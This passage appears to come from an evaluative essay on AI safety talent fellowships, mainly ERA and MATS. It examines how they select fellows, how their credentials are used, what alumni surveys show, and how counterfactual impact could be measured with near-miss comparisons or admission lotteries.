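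MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors as researchers, have a similar problem. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that no measure from students' applications predicted their performance or later research effort, even in a comparison of only the top and bottom fifths.

This evidence suggests that selectors can screen out weak applicants but are not very good at ranking the strong ones. ERA's essays and interviews may work better than a coding test, but ERA hasn't published the data to show it.

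### The strongest applicants or those who need it most

Even perfectly accurate application scores wouldn't be enough to decide whom to admit, because the applicant most likely to become an excellent researcher may also be the most likely to do so without ERA. In 2023 ERA turned away several people as over-qualified, so it wasn't simply picking the most accomplished applicants. It also considered favouring people with no other good options, which might have increased its counterfactual impact (the difference the programme made to what would have happened anyway). But it chose not to ask applicants about their other summer plans, because that would have rewarded them for pretending to have none.

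This was a sensible reason to keep the question off the form, but ERA could ask it after sending decisions, when applicants would have little to gain from lying. The answers would come too late for that year's selection, but would show what kinds of applicants tend to have alternatives. For instance, yeedrag turned down an ERA offer for a place on Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley. Even without the Astra offer, a place at ERA might have made less difference to yeedrag than to someone with no alternatives.

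In a discussion of Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), MATS co-leader Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS, by contrast, deliberately chooses the strongest applicants because it mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster. He said that good mentors are scarcer than good fellows and volunteer their time to work with the best fellows. He added that anyone with a better option, such as a permanent job, would presumably take it.

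Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, commented that outstanding applicants achieve more but are also the most likely to enter the field without help. A programme may therefore make the most difference to people near the cut-off. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, countered that the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined.

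The two sides disagree about numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose an outstanding applicant would do 100 units of good in the field and has a 90% chance of getting there without help, while a solid applicant would do 30 units and has a 40% chance. If the fellowship guarantees entry, it adds 10 units by taking the first and 18 by taking the second. But if the outstanding applicant would do 200 units, the fellowship adds 20 by taking them, and they become the better choice. Kidd's policy makes sense if talent varies enormously and selectors can recognise it, though MATS's own records give some reason to doubt that they can.

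### Fellowships as credentials

Critics of fellowships worry about credentialism, or judging people by the programmes on their CV instead of by their ability or work. If employers and later programmes filter applicants by past fellowships, people have a reason to collect them, and those who keep getting rejected may leave the field.

Some defenders see the filter as a benefit. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's post compared getting into a competitive programme to getting into a prestigious university, and thought this signal was useful to employers with little time for recruitment. Thomas-Walters agreed that screening is a real service, even if it doesn't bring anyone new into the field. But its value depends on how well the fellowship selects, because employers who rely on its choices also repeat its mistakes.

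The employers John Teichman interviewed for MATS said they learned more about a candidate from working with them, or from a trusted colleague's recommendation, than from credentials or even publications. By their account, a fellowship helps people get hired because an expert has watched them work. This is a good answer to the charge of credentialism, but only people admitted to a fellowship can earn that recommendation.

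In a survey of 123 MATS alumni reported in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

One programme also seems to help people get into the next. In *MATS fellow selection*, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other kind of reference, but it did little to help predict later performance once other information was taken into account. The document still recommends pointing these references out to reviewers, which would give connections more weight. MATS also advises people to strengthen their applications by joining other programmes first, such as SPAR, a part-time online research programme. This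 may be good advice because people learn from each programme, but it also encourages them to collect fellowships.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts the programmes into stages and places ERA one stage below MATS, level with SPAR. A commenter called it "wild" to group ERA with SPAR, because ERA is full-time, paid and competitive. The post also warns that repeated rejection can drive motivated people out of AI safety, but gives no figures for how many leave. Based on rejection letters from 20 organisations, it reports that many send every rejected applicant the same letter, however close they came to being accepted. In 2023 ERA gave feedback to 19 of the 23 people who asked for it. ERA's rejection emails also listed other opportunities, but they contained so many links that some went to spam, and those applicants thought ERA had never replied.

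ERA calls itself a "talent-first programme" that cares about "much more than just credentials". Applicants must be at least 18, and research experience is helpful but not required. ERA gave CVs little weight in 2023, which supports its claim to look beyond credentials. That year, people who had heard of ERA through friends or the effective altruism community also got in at about the same rate as everyone else, though a moderate bias would be hard to detect with only 31 fellows.

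Applicants may not need a degree, but being an insider may still help. Personal connections and effective altruism were the most common ways that applicants heard about ERA in 2023, and yeedrag thought that the final interview required a solid understanding of AI safety. ERA also offers its alumni letters of recommendation and invitation-only events, so the fellowship itself serves as a credential, even if ERA cares little about credentials when choosing fellows.

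### What near misses could show

Comparing people who barely got in with people who barely missed out can test whether winning a place brings an advantage. Their scores are nearly equal, so they should be about equally able on average, and any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the place itself. Thomas-Walters recommends this method for fellowships and cites a 2018 study of early-career research grants by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt as an example. None of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters audited, including ERA, had published a comparison with rejected applicants.

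Findings about grants would only partly apply to ERA, because a grant gives researchers money, while ERA also gives them a mentor, colleagues and training. If ERA's fellows did better than the applicants it narrowly rejected, we wouldn't know how much was due to training and how much to having ERA on their CV. Some of the gap could also come from rejected applicants getting discouraged and giving up. The gap could be small even if fellowships in general are very useful, because a rejected applicant might join another fellowship and do just as well.

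One commenter suggested choosing by lottery among similarly good applicants and giving those not chosen a certificate saying they had qualified. If employers took the certificate seriously, this would help separate the value of the credential from that of the training. Kidd argued against randomising admissions at MATS, because mentors choose their own fellows and admitting slightly weaker ones could waste the best mentors' time. Thomas-Walters replied that comparing past near misses would not require MATS to change whom it admits.

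ERA would struggle to make even that comparison alone. In 2023 it rejected only 49 people after an interview, across several subjects with separate cut-offs. In the 2027 round it makes its final choices by judging each application as a whole, so there may be no single score to compare. It would probably have to combine its data with those of other programmes and rank its finalists before making offers.

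## What surveys and alumni careers show about impact

After the summer of 2023, ERA asked its fellows to rate the programme out of 10. On average they gave 8.4 for knowledge gained, 7.7 for the events and 7.1 for improvement in their research skills. Many thought contact with other fellows was the most important part of the summer.

The low score for research skills is awkward for a programme that aims to produce researchers. Many fellows wanted more training in the methods their own projects needed. ERA admitted that it had tried to provide this with little success, because a project on the theory of AI agents needs different methods from a project on treaties. The talks and workshops also helped people with broad questions more than those with narrow ones.

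ERA had planned to spend more of the later weeks on networking, but most of its intended events with outside researchers didn't happen. August is a bad month for such events, and by then fellows wanted to get on with their research. Fellows still met people through mentors, managers, visits and speakers. One speaker invited the audience to get in touch, which led to several calls that ERA thought were very unlikely to have happened otherwise.

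Scores like these are useful for comparing parts of one programme, since the same people rated all of them. They gave ERA good reason to teach more methods and to announce its events earlier (one fellow gave the events 9 and their organisation 2). But nobody tested the fellows' research before and after the fellowship, so we don't know how much it improved. The scores also don't measure career changes. Someone who gave the fellowship a 10 could have already settled on the field, while someone who gave it a 6 might have changed their plans completely. So the 9.4 average that participants gave a recent MATS programme doesn't show that MATS has more impact than ERA.

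### Where ERA's fellows went

In its 2023 theory of change, ERA guessed from "rough googling" that about 80% of its alumni were doing work relevant to existential risk, including community-building, and that about 60% were doing direct research. Most of the alumni were still students, so these figures are better evidence of their interests than of their careers.

ERA also mentioned a forthcoming impact evaluation. When it published profiles of six alumni later that year, it warned that they were not a representative sample and said it was evaluating its impact in-house and "might publish it in the future". It doesn't appear to have done so. ERA's funder, Coefficient Giving, may know more. Ryan Kidd of MATS says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results, and he expects it did the same for its other large grantees.

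ERA's current page, *Alumni outcomes*, lists 27 alumni who work on reducing the risks of frontier AI, including four at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute and two at RAND. ERA has supported more than 200 people, so the list covers fewer than one in seven of them. The rest haven't necessarily left the field, because ERA presents the list as a selection and some fellows finished only this year. The list is also slightly out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at GovAI although the same page reports that Dennis now works at Microsoft.

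Three of the six people ERA profiled in 2023 are on the list. Two of the others had worked on nuclear risk and disaster risk, so they might have excellent careers that don't belong on a page about AI. ERA could look up all 31 fellows from 2023 in a day or two, which would be more useful than a much longer list of successes.

### What MATS has measured

MATS has published more, but not enough to show how many of its alumni stay in the field. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between late 2021 and summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and 29% were doing independent alignment research, a total of 78%.

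That response rate implies about 157 alumni (72 ÷ 0.46), of whom 85 didn't reply. Of the 72 who did, 78%, or 56, were in the field. The share among all alumni was therefore between about 36% (56 ÷ 157), if none of the 85 were in the field, and about 90% (141 ÷ 157), if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely. If people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in the field as people who did, the share was about 57%.

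The survey better supports ERA's assumption that networking leads to collaboration. At MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator, and 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. It gives these figures in an announcement without explaining them. The figures may be more reliable than the survey's, because MATS wrote in 2024 that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked.

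MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni is harder to use. MATS breaks down the careers of 106 of them by cohort, and combining the cohorts gives about 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies. Both figures can be right only if most people are counted in both groups, and it is unclear what the second group includes. The accompanying text gives a different range for safety organisations, "50–80%+". *MATS fellow selection* recommends treating the survey as an upper bound.

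Chris Clay compiled a dataset from more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 84 from ERA and 218 from MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* describes it as the largest alumni dataset in the field. Clay extracted some of the data with AI tools, judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition, and regarded the results as only a rough indication. The share working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure, and one reader was very surprised that it was so high.

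Clay's figures on how people move between fellowships depend less on judgement. About 20% of the ERA alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of those from MATS. ERA has particularly strong links with GovAI, and 13 people moved directly between the two. These moves complicate any claim about impact. If someone does a fellowship at ERA, then one at GovAI, and then gets a job, both organisations can count that person as a success, but the field has gained at most one researcher.

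### Alumni who work for AI companies

Another reader asked Clay how many fellows now work at the companies building the most advanced AI, and in which roles. A fellow who joins a team making models more powerful may add to the danger the fellowship is meant to reduce, but a loose count of "AI jobs" could still include them as a success. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30, worked at these companies, excluding people who were explicitly on safety teams.

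In the 2024 MATS survey, one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. Two others gave the same answer too late to be counted, and MATS described all three in a correction. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, though one also worked on alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve safety. Someone from MATS later put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among its alumni at 8 to 1, which implies a much larger share in capabilities work than the survey found.

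Whether eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher is a good enough ratio depends on how much harm the capabilities researcher does. If that harm equals the good one safety researcher does, the nine people together do as much good as seven safety researchers. The programme breaks even if the harm is eight times as large. Defenders of MATS think it is far smaller than that, because so many people already work on capabilities that one more makes little difference. Critics reply that some safety work also speeds up AI development by making today's models more reliable, which would mean that not all eight safety researchers should be counted as doing good.

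None of the 27 alumni on ERA's list is at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But ERA chose them as examples of people who are reducing risk, so we can't tell from the list how many other alumni went to those companies.

### Who would have entered the field anyway

Even a perfect count of alumni in good jobs would not measure ERA's counterfactual impact, because some of them would have got those jobs without ERA. Suppose 80% of a cohort of 31, or about 25 people, stay in the field. If 60% of the cohort, or about 19 people, would have entered it anyway, the fellowship has added about six. With the same retention rate, it has added 15 or 16 people if only 30% would have entered anyway, and one or two if 75% would have.

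This makes a large difference to the cost per fellow. If the 2023 grant of £661,720 paid only for that summer's fellowship, and the first set of numbers were true, ERA spent about £26,000 for each fellow who stayed in the field but £110,000 for each one it added. Displacement would raise the cost further. If three of the six added fellows took posts that nearly equal candidates would otherwise have filled, the field grew by only three people, although three employers also hired someone slightly better.

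People then working at Effective Altruism Cambridge ran a course on AI alignment in 2022. They accepted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. By 2024, 123 of the 342 did, an increase of 105. The organisers reread the original applications and found that only 20 of the 105 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. They credited the course for most of those 20 entering the field, and thought it had helped the other 85 find good roles sooner or do better in them. So fewer than one in five of the 105 had plausibly entered the field because of the course. ERA asks its applicants about their motivation, so it could reread its old applications in the same way.

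In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure would be more informative if MATS had reported the two answers separately. People also find it hard to judge what they would have done otherwise. Some respondents saw downsides to having done MATS. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another came away feeling out of place in the field.

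The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important finding, because such motivated people are the most likely to have found their own way into the field without the programme. That seems right for many of them. But someone might also offer to work unpaid because they couldn't find a similar mentor and colleagues outside MATS, in which case the programme made a big difference to them.

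MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster. Kidd thinks that without it, junior researchers would realistically have to apply for funding, move to a city with other safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. A programme that spares them this is useful even if they would have entered the field eventually. In the example above, bringing the 19 fellows into the field six months early adds nine and a half years of work. The six extra people add 18 years of work over the next three years, or 60 over the next ten. So acceleration is a larger share of the benefit if only the next few years count. In MATS's survey, 24% of alumni reported that the programme had brought a publication forward by at least a month.

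### The dispute over narrowing to AI

The difference between retention and counterfactual impact came up in a public argument about ERA's strategy. When ERA invited applications for its first AI-only fellowship in 2024, its former research manager for AI governance asked what had changed, since AI was already advancing quickly in 2023.

ERA replied that Cambridge had exceptional AI talent and that it worked closely with several of the university's AI research groups. It gave more weight to its alumni who had gone on to do significant research, particularly those from AI safety and governance. Four of the six people in its published profiles were working on AI safety. ERA added that this was limited evidence about fellows in other subjects. It thought that people early in their careers could make a difference more easily at AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear policy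 or climate change, and that it was a good time to influence how AI developed.

The former manager was proud of the AI fellows but didn't accept their record as evidence. They were more senior on average than the other fellows, some had several years of work experience, and there were many more of them. AI jobs had also multiplied over the previous year, although so had applicants. A second former manager, who had looked after the climate fellows, pointed out that there had only ever been seven. Five had taken part the previous summer, and only about three of the five had been free to take a job for more than three months. In another non-AI subject, 75% of the 2022 fellows now worked on existential risk from AI or had doctoral offers to do so, about as good as the record of that year's AI fellows.

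ERA's count of four out of six is even weaker evidence of impact than its critics suggested. All four had been AI fellows, so the figure mainly reflects whom ERA chose to profile.

The climate manager thought ERA's best argument was that junior people could get jobs more easily in AI, and on balance believed this supported the change. But easier hiring also makes it more likely that a fellow would have found a job without ERA, or that someone almost as good would otherwise have taken the job. The manager knew of a few rejected applicants who later got similar roles. Fellows in some other subjects had less background in existential risk, so ERA may have changed their plans more, though with less predictable results.

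ERA may still have made the right choice. If AI is by far the most urgent risk, a fellowship that adds three people to AI safety may do more good than one that adds six to climate research. That argument depends on how important AI is and what jobs are available, and ERA could have made it without comparing its alumni.

### Tests that could settle it

The climate manager's remark about rejected applicants is an informal version of the near-miss comparison that Thomas-Walters recommends. In the full version, programmes would check whether each person worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find most of this on public profiles, without a survey. Programmes would need consent or another legal basis to reuse applicants' scores. One participant in the discussion of the proposal also wanted programmes to publish their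 definitions and methods in advance, and to have the careers classified by someone who didn't know who had been a fellow.

This comparison measures the effect on people near the cut-off. That would help a funder decide whether to pay for 40 places instead of 30, but it can't measure the effect on the best participants, who may account for most of the fellowship's value.

A lottery among equally good finalists would give cleaner evidence, but it needs a lot of finalists. If 80% of the winners and 60% of the losers ended up in the field, ERA would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If it filled ten places per round by lottery and ran two rounds a year, this would take four years. Eight programmes that each filled ten places this way could do it in one round. Kidd opposes randomising admissions at MATS but could see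 some value in it for comparing fellowships with other ways of spending the money.

Thomas-Walters's audit found no published example of either test, but ML4Good says it aims to include a comparison group or follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort. AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which traced the careers of 101 participants before and after the camp and judged who would have succeeded without it. The evaluation had no control group, and Arb Research acknowledged that people who seemed to have advanced sharply might not have needed the camp. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes over time among attendees of the movement's EAGx conferences with changes in a comparison group.

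Lotteries and near-miss comparisons also don't measure displacement, and can hide it. If a winner takes a job that a loser would otherwise have got, the fellowship looks successful, but the field is no larger. Only employers can say how often this happens. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, whenever they fill a post, who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The closest evidence so far comes from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.
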